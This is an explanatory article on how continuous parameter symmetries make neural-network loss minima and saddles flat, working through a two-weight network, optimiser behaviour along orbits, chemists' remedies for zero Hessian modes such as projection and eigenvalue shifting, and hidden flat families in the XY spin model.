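# Continuous symmetries of neural network loss functions: how they create flat stationary manifolds and how to break them

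## How a continuous symmetry makes a stationary point flat

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Different weights often give the same function. For example, if a hidden unit passes on the sum of its inputs, then doubling the weights going into it and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged. The same is true if we multiply and divide by 1.01, or by any factor closer to 1. A family of weight changes like this, which keeps the loss the same and includes arbitrarily small changes, is called a continuous symmetry of the loss. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists continuous symmetries for linear layers, several kinds of nonlinear unit, normalisation layers and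 the attention layers of transformers.

A continuous symmetry usually rules out isolated minima. The best weight settings form a curve or surface along which the loss has no slope or curvature. The same thing happens when chemists compute the shapes of molecules, because a molecule's energy does not change when the whole molecule moves or turns. The lack of curvature causes problems for some algorithms but barely affects others. Both the flatness and its effects follow from two short identities that can be derived using only the chain rule.

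### Slope, curvature and a two-weight network

The loss L(θ) is a function of θ, the list of all the weights. The gradient ∇L, the vector of first partial derivatives, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second partial derivatives. It is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along a straight line in the direction of its eigenvector.

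A stationary point is a weight setting at which the gradient is zero. If all the Hessian's eigenvalues there are positive, the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The index of a stationary point is the number of negative eigenvalues, which *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) describes as the dimension of the Hessian's negative eigenspace. A direction with eigenvalue zero is a zero mode. Second derivatives alone do not determine whether the loss rises, falls or stays constant along a zero mode.

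The smallest network with a continuous symmetry has one input, one linear hidden unit and one output. With weights a and b it multiplies its input by ab. If the right answer is to multiply by 1, the squared-error loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)².

This function is a standard test case. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, uses it to study gradient descent with large steps, and so do Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, with a general target in place of 1. Its derivatives are

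∇L = (ab − 1)·(b, a), and H has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²).

The gradient vanishes in two cases only. Either ab = 1, which is a hyperbola with two branches, or a = b = 0.

On the hyperbola the loss is zero, so every point there is a global minimum. The Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), with determinant a²b² − 1 = 0 and trace a² + b², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero mode is (a, −b). The other eigenvector, (b, a), is perpendicular to it and points straight across the valley.

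At the origin, the Hessian has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues −1 and 1. The loss falls along the line a = b and rises along the line a = −b, so the origin is a saddle of index 1 with no zero mode.

### Symmetry, generator and orbit

A parameter symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged wherever it starts. In the example, for any real number t,

T_t(a,b) = (eᵗa, e⁻ᵗb)

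keeps the product ab, and with it the loss. The exponential is only a convenient way of writing a positive scale factor, so that t = 0 means no change. These transformations form a group: two of them in succession make another, and each has an inverse.

The generator v(θ) is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the weights, given by the derivative of T_t(θ) with respect to t at t = 0. Here v = (a, −b), which is the zero mode on the hyperbola. The generator is a vector field, with one vector at each weight setting, and its dependence on θ matters below.

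The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetry transformations T_t can reach from it. The orbit of (1, 1) is the branch of ab = 1 on which both weights are positive. The orbit of (2, 1) is the corresponding branch of ab = 2, where the loss is ½ throughout. The orbit of the origin contains only the origin, since rescaling zero gives zero.

If one point of an orbit is stationary, every point is. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) proves this by using the derivative of the transformation between two points to relate their gradients. The result also follows without calculation, because the transformation maps a small neighbourhood of one point onto a small neighbourhood of the other and preserves every loss value. If the loss is level to first order around one point, it is therefore level to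 first order around the other, and if one point is a minimum, so is the other. The orbit of a stationary point is thus either a single point or a flat stationary manifold (a connected curve or surface of stationary points on which the loss is exactly constant).

The curvature across an orbit of stationary points can vary from point to point, and it can grow without limit. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) but 100.01 at (10, 0.1), which is on the same orbit. The signs of the eigenvalues stay the same, so the index is constant along the orbit.

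### The two identities

The invariance condition is L(T_t(θ)) = L(θ), for every t and every θ. Differentiating it with respect to t at t = 0 gives the gradient identity:

∇L(θ) · v(θ) = 0.

The gradient is perpendicular to the generator everywhere. In the example, the dot product of the gradient (ab − 1)(b, a) and the generator (a, −b) is (ab − 1)(ab − ab) = 0.

Because this holds at every θ, one may differentiate it again, this time with respect to the weights. The product rule gives two terms, one from the change in the gradient and one from the change in the generator:

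H v = −(Dv)ᵀ ∇L,

where Dv is the matrix of partial derivatives of the generator and the superscript T means its transpose. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derived both constraints for differentiable symmetries of network losses in general. At a stationary point the right-hand side is zero. Then Hv = 0, and the generator, if it is not itself the zero vector, is a zero mode.

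Away from stationary points, the Hessian identity generally doesn't force a zero eigenvalue. At (2, 1), for example, the product is 2 instead of 1, the gradient is (1, 2), the generator is v = (2, −1), and the Hessian has rows (1, 3) and (3, 4). The Hessian sends v to (2 − 3, 6 − 4) = (−1, 2). Dv is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, so −(Dv)ᵀ∇L = −(1, −2) = (−1, 2), the same nonzero vector. The Hessian's eigenvalues at this point are about −0.85 and 5.85.

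| Point (a, b) | Loss | Gradient | Generator | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 and 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (10, −0.1) | 0 and 100.01 |
| (2, 1) | ½ | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | −0.85 and 5.85 |
| (0, 0) | ½ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 and 1 |

The loss is constant along the orbit through (2, 1) but has curvature in the orbit's direction, because the Hessian measures curvature along straight lines and the orbit bends. On the straight line (2 + 2s, 1 − s) the product is 2 − 2s², so the loss is ½(1 − 2s²)². This falls as s moves away from zero, because the line leaves the curve ab = 2 on the side nearer the minimum. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives an example with the opposite sign, the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which has a circular valley. From a point outside the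 circle, a straight step tangent to the point's orbit leads slightly further out, so the loss rises. In both cases the curvature along the orbit's direction depends on the gradient, so it disappears at stationary points.

If the generator is the same vector everywhere, its derivative Dv is zero and the zero mode is present at every weight setting. Kunin and colleagues give the example of softmax, which turns a network's output scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss has zero curvature along the corresponding shift of the last layer's biases throughout training.

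The other refinement concerns symmetries that preserve the network's function and not only its loss. The Hessian is the sum of a Gauss–Newton part, which comes from the slope of the network's outputs, and a residual part, which comes from the outputs' curvature weighted by the remaining error. Kühn and Rosenow point out that for these symmetries the Gauss–Newton part sends the generator to zero at any weights. In the two-weight network, this part has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Multiplying it by (a, −b) gives zero, so the vector (−1, 2) found at (2, 1) comes entirely from the residual part.

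### Counting the flat directions

One continuous symmetry gives the Hessian one zero eigenvalue at a stationary point where the symmetry's generator is not zero. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) states that if the generators of several symmetries span q dimensions at a stationary point, the Hessian there has at least q zero eigenvalues.

That number is the dimension of the orbit, and a simple formula gives it:

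dimension of the orbit = dimension of the group − dimension of the subgroup that fixes the point.

The dimension of a group is the number of independent continuous parameters in it. A point's isotropy group is the subgroup of transformations that leave the point unchanged. In the example, the group has dimension 1. At any point other than the origin, only T₀ leaves the weights unchanged, so the isotropy group has dimension 0 and the orbit has dimension 1 − 0 = 1. At the origin, every T_t leaves the weights unchanged, so the isotropy group has dimension 1 and the orbit has dimension 1 − 1 = 0. This is why the origin is an isolated saddle even though the loss is just as symmetric there as anywhere else.

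The same formula applies to a larger linear network, in which a matrix V takes n inputs to h hidden units and a matrix U takes those to m outputs, so that the network computes UV. For any invertible h×h matrix M, replacing V by MV and U by UM⁻¹ preserves the product. These transformations form a group of dimension h². Zhao and colleagues calculate the dimension of the orbit for randomly chosen weights. If h is no larger than the greater of n and m, only the identity matrix fixes typical weights, and the orbit has the full h² dimensions. With a wider hidden layer, some transformations leave the weights unchanged because they act only on parts of the hidden space that the weights do not use. These form a subgroup of dimension (h − n)(h − m), so the orbit has h² − (h − n)(h − m) = h(n + m) − nm dimensions. With two inputs, two outputs and three hidden units, the orbit has 9 − 1 = 8 dimensions.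 The network has twelve weights, which leaves four other directions, equal to the number of entries in the 2×2 matrix UV.

Saddles can be flat too. *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks* (Mehta, Chen and colleagues, 2018) solves for all the stationary points of a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, fitted to five data points. The stationary points are an isolated saddle with all weights zero, a curve of saddles and a curve of minima. Points on the same curve differ only by a factor α on the first layer and 1/α on the second. Any algorithm that looks for stationary points of such a loss will encounter flat saddles as well as flat minima.

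### Discrete symmetries give copies

Swapping two hidden units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves a network's function unchanged. A layer of h interchangeable units has h! such rearrangements, so a typical minimum is one of h! equivalent minima. These symmetries don't make the loss flat, because no continuous path of permutations leads away from the identity, and so there is no derivative at t = 0 and no generator. In the dimension formula, a finite group has dimension zero, and so do its orbits.

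The two-weight loss also has discrete symmetries. Changing the sign of both weights exchanges the two branches of the hyperbola, and swapping a with b reflects each branch onto itself. These symmetries don't create the zero mode, which comes from rescaling.

Discrete symmetries constrain the loss at the points they leave unchanged. Yang and Ziyin show that at a fixed point of a linear discrete symmetry, the transformation must leave the gradient unchanged, and that for reflections, the Hessian has no cross terms between the directions the reflection preserves and those it reverses. The sign change fixes only the origin, where the gradient must equal its own negative, so it is zero and the origin is stationary. The swap fixes the line a = b, where the Hessian's eigenvectors must be (1, 1) and (1, −1). At the point (1, 1), their eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The swap explains the eigenvectors but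 not the zero eigenvalue, which comes from the rescaling symmetry.

### Three things that people call flat

Much confusion in the literature comes from the word "flat", and Mehta and colleagues separate three meanings of it.

The loss is exactly constant along the hyperbola ab = 1. Every point on the hyperbola is stationary, and each of its two branches is connected and extends to infinity.

A wide minimum is a region in which the loss is low and nearly constant. The function ½x² + ½(0.001y)² has a single minimum, at the origin, with a curvature of one millionth in the y direction. The loss still rises in that direction, though someone training a network might never notice. Most of the debate on whether "flat minima" generalise better to new data is about wide minima. Continuous symmetries complicate that debate because the parameters (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) can give the same function, yet the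 largest curvature is 2 at the first point and 100 at the second. Mehta and colleagues recount the resulting objection that a network can be rewritten as an equivalent network with an arbitrarily sharp minimum.

The remaining case is an isolated stationary point at which the Hessian happens to be singular, meaning that it has a zero eigenvalue. The function x⁴ has a single minimum at zero, and its second derivative there is zero. This is a real obstacle to optimisation, as *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) explains: gradient descent on x⁴ converges more slowly than any geometric sequence, and Newton's method, which normally roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step, only shrinks the error by a constant factor. (The factor is easy to find: x − 4x³/12x² = ⅔x.)

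Neither a zero eigenvalue nor a plot of the loss along the zero mode can distinguish an exactly flat manifold from an isolated singular point. From a minimum (a, b) on the hyperbola, the straight line (a + as, b − bs) has product 1 − s² and loss ½s⁴, which looks just like the isolated minimum of x⁴. The loss stays constant only along the hyperbola itself. A known generator distinguishes the two cases because it gives the curve along which the loss is constant. Without a known generator, a zero eigenvalue does not prove a symmetry of the weights. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces large sets of zero modes in small ReLU networks to invariances of the Hessian that the symmetries of the weights do not account for.

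For exactly flat manifolds, the natural replacement for the condition that all eigenvalues are positive is the Morse–Bott property. *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) describes this property as allowing the stationary points to form a smooth manifold, as long as the Hessian is non-degenerate in the directions perpendicular to it. The hyperbola has this property because the curvature across it is a² + b², which is at least 2.

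### What optimisers do on an orbit

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, times a step size η, from the weights. By the gradient identity, the step has no component along the generator at its starting point, so the gradient doesn't push the weights along an orbit. According to Moon, one step near a minimum (a, b) of the example multiplies a small displacement by 1 along the orbit and by 1 − η(a² + b²) across it. A displacement across the orbit therefore shrinks geometrically if η(a² + b²) is below 2, while one along the orbit remains. Every point on the orbit has the same loss, so the remaining displacement does no harm and the zero mode doesn't slow plain gradient descent.

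The symmetry affects where training ends. In the limit of very small steps, a² − b² stays constant in this example, so the starting point determines the endpoint. Large steps change that, because gradient descent has an expanding direction wherever a² + b² exceeds 2/η on the hyperbola. Moon notes that for η above 1 this is true of the whole hyperbola. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis find that when the step is large enough for the weights to bounce between the walls of the valley, the bouncing moves them along the valley towards equal sizes of a and b.

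Flat manifolds cause more trouble for methods that invert the Hessian. On the manifold, the Hessian has no inverse. Near the manifold, the inverse is very large in the direction of the zero mode, so small errors in the gradient can become long steps along the orbit. Mehta and colleagues warn of numerical instability in any solver built on Newton's iterations.

Momentum methods add a fraction of their earlier steps to the current one. A gradient step is perpendicular to the generator at the point where it starts, but the generator turns as the weights move. After one step of size 0.1 from (2, 1), the weights are (1.9, 0.8) and the generator is (1.9, −0.8). Its inner product with the old gradient (1, 2) is 0.3, so the old step now has a component along the orbit. The loss is constant in that direction, so no gradient opposes the motion, and it stops only as the contributions of old steps decay.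 *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for $C^2$ functions* (2026) proves that Nesterov's method still converges at a geometric rate near a manifold of minima, under a condition equivalent to Morse–Bott.

Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This alone is enough to stop the step from being perpendicular to the orbit. At (2, 1), the division turns the gradient (1, 2) into roughly (1, 1), whose inner product with the generator (2, −1) is about 1. Adam therefore moves the weights along the orbit from its first step, even though the loss does not change in that direction.

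## Molecules and spin models: four ways to handle zero modes

Chemists encountered zero modes when searching for stable molecular shapes. The energy of a molecule in empty space depends only on how its atoms sit relative to one another. Most programs store the position of every atom, so each stable shape belongs to a continuous family of copies in other places and orientations. The four common remedies are to fix some of the coordinates, project the symmetry directions out of the Hessian, replace the zero eigenvalues with large ones, or add a term to the energy that breaks the symmetry. Only the last changes the energy function. All four require knowing which symmetries the energy has. The XY model, a model of magnetism, shows what can go wrong when flat directions remain after the known symmetry has been removed.

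### Six zero modes in a molecule

A molecule of N atoms has 3N position coordinates, and its energy V corresponds to a network's loss. A minimum of V is a stable shape, and a saddle of index 1 is a transition state that the molecule crosses between stable shapes.

Three of the generators are translations, which move every atom by the same vector, and the other three are rotations. A rotation about an axis with unit vector n initially moves an atom at position r in the direction n × r. Translations and rotations together form a group of dimension 6. If the atoms don't all lie on one line, only the identity leaves every atom where it is, so the orbit also has dimension 6. *Reaction Path Hamiltonian for Polyatomic Molecules* (Miller, Handy and Adams, 1979) gives 3N − 6 non-zero eigenvalues at a minimum or saddle, which belong to vibrations, and 6 zero eigenvalues. Water, with three atoms and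 nine coordinates, has three vibrations.

In a linear molecule such as carbon dioxide, a rotation about the line through the atoms moves none of them. The isotropy group has dimension 1, so there are only five zero modes and the molecule has four vibrations.

### A two-atom molecule in the plane

A smaller example makes the difference between translations and rotations visible. Take two atoms in a plane, at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and join them by a spring with stiffness 1 and rest length 1. The energy is

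V = ½(r − 1)²,

where r is the distance between the atoms. There are four coordinates and three symmetries: a shift in x, a shift in y and a rotation.

If the molecule lies along the x-axis, the Hessian splits into two blocks. The block for x₁ and x₂ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The block for y₁ and y₂ is the same matrix multiplied by (r − 1)/r. In each block, moving both atoms together has eigenvalue zero, and moving them in opposite directions has twice the block's coefficient. The four eigenvalues are therefore

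- 0 and 0 for the two translations,
- 2 for stretching the bond,
- 2(r − 1)/r for rotation.

At the rest length r = 1, the rotation eigenvalue is zero, which leaves one non-zero eigenvalue and three zeros. If we stretch the bond to 1.1, the translation eigenvalues stay at zero, but the rotation eigenvalue becomes 2 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.18. If we compress the bond to 0.9, the rotation eigenvalue is about −0.22.

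As in the two-weight network, this curvature comes from moving in a straight line rather than along the orbit. If two atoms start to rotate but then continue in a straight line, they move further apart, which raises the energy of a stretched molecule and lowers the energy of a compressed one.

The Hessian identity Hv = −(Dv)ᵀ∇V gives the same numbers. With the stretched molecule centred at the origin and coordinates ordered (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), the rotation generator is v = (0, −0.55, 0, 0.55) and the gradient is (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0). The matrix Dv rotates each atom's coordinates by 90 degrees, so the right-hand side is (0, −0.1, 0, 0.1), which is 0.18 times v. For a translation, Dv is zero, so translations are zero modes at every geometry.

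### Steps that divide by an eigenvalue

Newton's method approximates the energy near the current geometry by a quadratic function and jumps to the stationary point of that function. Wales, in *Energy Landscapes* (lecture slides that share a title with the same chemist's 2003 textbook), writes the step as −H⁻¹G, where G is the gradient. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, this is

step = −g/b,

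with g the component of the gradient and b the eigenvalue.

Near a zero mode, this formula divides a small gradient error by a small eigenvalue. Suppose the two-atom molecule has nearly converged, with a bond length of 1.001. Its rotation eigenvalue is about 0.002. If the computed gradient contains an error of 0.001 in the rotation direction, Newton's method takes a step of length 0.5 in that direction. Because the step is straight, it stretches the molecule as well as turning it, which lengthens the bond to about 1.23 and raises the energy from 0.0000005 to 0.025.

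Newton's method can converge to a stationary point of any index, so chemists searching for transition states prefer eigenvector-following, which controls the direction of travel along each eigenvector. Simons and Nichols describe the basic scheme in *Strategies for Walking on Potential Energy Surfaces Using Local Quadratic Approximations*. The search steps downhill along every eigenvector to find a minimum, or uphill along one and downhill along the rest to find a transition state. The uphill direction is often the one with the lowest eigenvalue. In the compressed two-atom molecule, the lowest eigenvalue is −0.22 and belongs to rotation, so the search would try to climb in a direction that only turns the molecule.

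Eigenvector-following also changes the denominator. In Q-Chem's *Eigenvector-Following (EF) Algorithm* (2026), part of the manual of a quantum-chemistry program, the step is −g/(b − λ), where the shift λ keeps the step pointing the right way and goes to zero as the search converges. Wales's slides give a version with a separate shift for each eigenvector. For a minimisation it simplifies to

step = −2g/(|b| + √(b² + 4g²)).

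When |b| is much larger than |g|, the step is close to −g/|b|. When b is zero, the step has length 1, however small g is. The formula therefore limits the step along a zero mode, but it can still turn a rounding error into a full-sized step. In the example above, it gives a step of 0.41, compared with 0.5 for Newton's method.

### Fixing coordinates

The oldest remedy is probably to fix enough coordinates that the molecule can no longer move or turn as a whole. In the planar example, we can set x₁ = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0, which puts the first atom at the origin and the second on the x-axis, leaving x₂ as the only variable. In three dimensions, we need to fix six coordinates.

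MOPAC, another quantum-chemistry program, does this through its input format, which describes each atom by a distance, an angle and a twist angle relative to earlier atoms. In its methyl chloride example, eight of these numbers are flagged so that the program doesn't change them. Two are real constraints on bond lengths. The other six, three for the first atom and three for the second and third, remove the molecule's overall motion.

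Fixing coordinates does not alter the energy, and it cannot create false stationary points as long as the symmetries move the fixed coordinates. The search makes the gradient zero only in the free coordinates. But for a molecule in the plane, the gradient is perpendicular to all three symmetry generators, which gives three linear equations for its three remaining components. If the equations are independent, those components are zero too. The equations are not independent when a symmetry no longer changes the coordinate that was fixed to remove it. With the first atom at the origin, a rotation changes y₂ at a rate x₂, so the constraint y₂ = 0 does not remove the rotation if the two atoms coincide. A twist angle has the same problem when three successive atoms lie on a line.

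Fixing coordinates removes one row and one column from the Hessian for each fixed coordinate, but the remaining eigenvalues depend on the choice of coordinates. In the example, the only remaining entry is the second derivative with respect to x₂, which is 1, while the stretching eigenvalue of the full Hessian is 2. A discrete symmetry also remains. A half-turn about the pinned atom sends x₂ to −x₂, so the molecule has equivalent minima at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

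### Projection

Projection keeps all 3N coordinates and removes the symmetry directions from the Hessian. Write the generators at the current geometry as perpendicular unit vectors v̂₁, …, v̂_q, where q is the number of symmetry directions, and define the matrix P = v̂₁v̂₁ᵀ + … + v̂_q v̂_qᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its part along the symmetry directions and discards the rest. The projected Hessian is

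H_P = (I − P)H(I − P).

The program computes the generators from the atomic positions, so it doesn't need to identify which eigenvectors are rotations. It also applies I − P to the gradient, which removes the error that caused the false step of length 0.5.

To study chemical reactions, Miller and colleagues follow the path of steepest descent from a transition state to a minimum and compute the vibrations at points along the way. At a stationary point, diagonalising the Hessian separates the rotations from the vibrations. Elsewhere on the path the gradient is not zero, so the rotations have non-zero eigenvalues and mix with the vibrations. Miller and colleagues therefore project out the rotations, along with the direction of the path itself, which leaves 3N − 7 vibrations and seven exact zeros. Their formulas use mass-weighted coordinates, in which each position is multiplied by the square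 root of the atom's mass, because vibration frequencies depend on mass as well as stiffness.

In the stretched two-atom molecule, projection changes the rotation eigenvalue from 0.18 to 0 and leaves the stretching eigenvalue at 2. The projected matrix still has no inverse, so the program must skip the zero eigenvalues when it computes a step. For n coordinates, projection takes roughly n²q operations, far fewer than the roughly n³ that a full diagonalisation takes.

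Projection made it practical to search in Cartesian coordinates (x, y and z positions). *Locating stationary points for clusters in cartesian coordinates* combines eigenvector-following with a projection operator, as Baker and Hehre suggested, and compares this method with searches in distances and angles for a wide range of model clusters. The Cartesian searches generally converged faster and avoided several problems with the angular coordinates.

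### Eigenvalue shifting

Eigenvalue shifting does the opposite to the zero modes. It adds a large curvature σ along each symmetry direction:

H′ = H + σ(v̂₁v̂₁ᵀ + … + v̂_q v̂_qᵀ).

At a stationary point, each v̂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, so its eigenvalue becomes σ and the others don't change. The matrix is now invertible if the symmetry directions were its only zero modes. With σ equal to one million, the gradient error of 0.001 leads to a step of one billionth.

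The program adds σ only to the matrix it uses to choose a step, so the molecule's energy and gradient do not change, and the search stops at the same stationary points.

Away from a stationary point, shifting gives nearly the same vibrations as projection. If the Hessian couples a rotation to a vibration with strength c, the shift leaves an error of about c²/σ in the vibrational eigenvalue. With c = 0.1 and σ = 10⁶, the error is about 10⁻⁸. But a needlessly large σ reduces precision, because adding a number of size 10⁶ to matrix entries of size 1 loses about six of the sixteen digits a computer normally stores.

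*Eigenvalue Shifting* (Wales, 1999) reports that OPTIM, Wales's program for finding minima, transition states and the paths between them, switched from projection to shifting in April 1999 because shifting seemed simpler and more efficient, especially in its use of memory. A projector stored as a full matrix takes as much space as the Hessian, whereas a program can add the products v̂v̂ᵀ to the Hessian entry by entry. The *OPTIM User Guide* (Wales, updated January 2026) still has a section on eigenvalue shifting. According to the program's keyword list, the default shift is 10⁶, and users must make it large enough to put the shifted eigenvalues at the top of the spectrum. This keeps a transition state search from treating them as the lowest mode.

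The shifted directions have to match the symmetries of the energy. Wales gives the example of ions in a trap. The trap pulls the ions towards its centre, so moving the whole cluster sideways raises the energy, and only the rotations need shifting. In a simulation with periodic boundaries, where a box of atoms repeats endlessly in all directions, only the translations need shifting, because the box has fixed axes and turning its contents changes the energy. Shifting a direction that is not a symmetry would suppress a real force and slow the search down.

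MOPAC uses shifting to analyse vibrations. According to its *Mechanism of the frame in FORCE calculation*, the program computes the three translations and the two or three rotations from the geometry and gives them artificial stiffnesses of 500, 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1000 millidynes per ångström, far above the stiffness of any chemical bond. It then diagonalises the matrix and subtracts the artificial values. The motions don't mix with one another because the six values differ, and they don't mix with slow vibrations because the values are large.

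After the subtraction, the translation eigenvalues should be exactly zero at any geometry, but the rotation eigenvalues should be zero only at a stationary point, so MOPAC treats their remaining size as a measure of the error in the geometry. In the two-atom molecule, for example, a leftover rotation eigenvalue of 0.18 means that 2(r − 1)/r = 0.18, so the bond length r is 1.1 when it should be 1.

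### Adding a symmetry-breaking term

The remaining technique changes the energy by adding a term that depends on the molecule's position and orientation, so that one combination of the two has lower energy than the others.

A natural first attempt for the two-atom molecule is to attach every coordinate to the origin by an equally weak spring:

V + ½c(x₁² + y₁² + x₂² + y₂²).

This stops the molecule from drifting, since both translations now have eigenvalue c. But the new term depends only on the atoms' distances from the origin, which rotations about the origin preserve. The rotation is therefore a residual symmetry, and its zero mode remains, as with the trapped ions. The springs also shorten the bond to 1/(1 + c/2), or 0.952 for c = 0.1.

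Unequal springs also remove the rotational zero mode. If the x-coordinates have a coefficient of 0.01 and the y-coordinates 0.02, the molecule has the lowest energy when it lies along the x-axis, where its rotation eigenvalue is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. Lying along the y-axis is also stationary, but the eigenvalue there is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the point is a saddle. Two minima and two saddles replace the circle of equally good orientations. Some saddles are unavoidable here because any smooth function that varies around a circle has a highest point as well as a lowest one.

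A symmetry-breaking term takes little computation, since it adds one simple expression to the energy and its derivatives. It works with any optimiser, including methods that never compute a Hessian. However, it generally moves the stationary points. A weaker term moves them less but also leaves less curvature in the former zero modes.

OPTIM has a keyword that adds such a term for clusters of rigid bodies, in the form of a field that tends to align them. The field is meant to fix searches that run into trouble when rotations of the bodies have very small eigenvalues. According to OPTIM's keyword list, it should lift the zero eigenvalues roughly in proportion to its strength.

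Chemists have used the same approach on a neural network. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Energy landscapes for machine learning*, trained small networks to predict which of four stable shapes a three-atom cluster would relax to. The outputs went through a softmax, so adding the same constant to every output bias left the loss unchanged, which gave it a zero mode. They found that a squared penalty on all the parameters removed this zero mode, but a penalty that left out the biases did not. Equal coefficients are enough here because the symmetry is a translation. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squares, the curvature along the shift is 2λ.

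The table compares the four techniques for a system with n coordinates and q symmetry directions. The eigenvalues are those of the two-atom molecule at its minimum, and the last row uses the unequal springs.

| Technique | What changes | Eigenvalues | Energy surface | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing coordinates | Delete q rows and columns of H | 1 | Same, restricted to a slice | Less work, but the choice can fail at special geometries |
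| Projection | (I − P)H(I − P) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Same | About n²q operations; zeros remain to be skipped |
| Eigenvalue shifting | H + σ Σ v̂v̂ᵀ | 2, σ, σ, σ | Same | About n²q operations; σ must be large enough |
| Symmetry-breaking term | V plus a small non-invariant term | 2.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | Changed | Stationary points usually move |

Projection and shifting work without storing the Hessian. For example, a program can multiply the shifted matrix by a vector u by computing Hu and adding σ(v̂·u)v̂ for each symmetry direction. Many other tools from this field do not scale as easily. In *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*, Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024) put the limit for mapping a loss surface using minima and transition states at perhaps 10,000 variables.

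### Zeros that are not on the list

Fixing, projecting and shifting handle only the directions that the programmer supplies, but molecular programs sometimes encounter others. OPTIM's keyword list describes two examples.

Some particles have a direction, as magnets do, and OPTIM stores it as two angles, which work like latitude and longitude. If a particle points exactly along the vertical axis, changing its longitude does nothing, so the Hessian gains an extra zero eigenvalue. This zero comes from the coordinates, not from an additional symmetry of the energy. OPTIM detects the alignment and rotates the whole cluster to a random orientation.

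The other example comes from calculations of quantum effects that represent one molecule as a ring of many copies joined by springs. Moving each copy to the position of the next is a discrete symmetry, which by itself creates no zero mode. With enough copies, however, each move becomes so small that the symmetry is almost continuous, and an additional zero eigenvalue can appear. OPTIM has an option to project it out.

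In both examples, someone noticed the extra zero and found its cause. The XY model has extra flat directions that are much harder to notice.

### The XY model

The XY model is a simplified magnet. Each site i of a lattice holds a spin, an arrow of fixed length that can point in any direction in a plane, and the angle θᵢ gives its direction. Neighbouring spins prefer to point the same way. The energy is

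E = −Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours. On a square lattice whose opposite edges are joined, every spin has four neighbours.

The energy depends only on differences between angles, so adding the same number α to every angle leaves it unchanged. The generator is (1, 1, …, 1), and its zero mode is present at every configuration, as for a translation of a molecule. The usual remedy is to fix one angle, such as the last, at zero.

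In *Exploring the energy landscape of XY models*, Nerattini, Kastner and colleagues (2012) asked whether the stationary points of this energy reveal the magnet's phase transition temperature. They tested a criterion based on stationary points where a suitably rescaled Hessian determinant goes to zero as the lattice grows. The theory behind the criterion assumes that every stationary point is isolated and has a Hessian without zero eigenvalues. Fixing one angle was supposed to guarantee this.

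A spin configuration is stationary if the forces on every spin cancel, meaning that the sum of sin(θₖ − θⱼ) over the neighbours j of each site k is zero. Any pattern in which each spin points up (angle 0) or down (angle π) is stationary, because every sine is zero. Nerattini and colleagues sampled 250,000 such patterns on each of three two-dimensional lattices, with 16, 24 and 32 spins along each side, and another 48,000 on a lattice with 64. The rescaled determinant showed no tendency to vanish at any energy. They also ran a modified Newton search and found no stationary points with singular Hessians.

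Nevertheless, they proved that such points exist, and that their number grows exponentially with the number of spins.

### Caged spins

The construction starts from a single spin with two neighbours pointing up and two pointing down. If the spin has angle θ, the energy of its four bonds is

−2cos θ − 2cos(θ − π) = −2cos θ + 2cos θ = 0

for every θ. The pulls of the neighbours cancel and the spin can turn freely. On its own, this is not enough for a family of stationary points, because the turning spin exerts a changing force on its neighbours.

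Nerattini and colleagues cancel those forces by placing free spins along a diagonal of the lattice, with successive spins pointing in opposite directions. Their example has 8×8 spins, but the same idea fits on a 4×4 lattice with its opposite edges joined:

```
→   ↑   •   ↑
↓   ←   ↓   •
•   ↑   →   ↑
↓   •   ↓   ←
```

Each dot can be an up or a down spin. The horizontal arrows form the diagonal, and each has two neighbours pointing up and two pointing down. Each vertical arrow next to the diagonal has two diagonal neighbours, one pointing right and one pointing left. Their forces on it cancel, and still cancel if all the diagonal spins turn by the same angle α, because the two neighbours remain opposite. The whole lattice is therefore stationary for every α, with the same energy.

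Fixing one spin does not prevent this, because the diagonal and the rest of the lattice can still turn relative to each other, whichever of them contains the fixed spin. Nerattini and colleagues describe the vertical spins beside the diagonal as a cage that shields it from the rest of the lattice. On larger lattices, several separate diagonals can turn independently, which gives families with two or more parameters.

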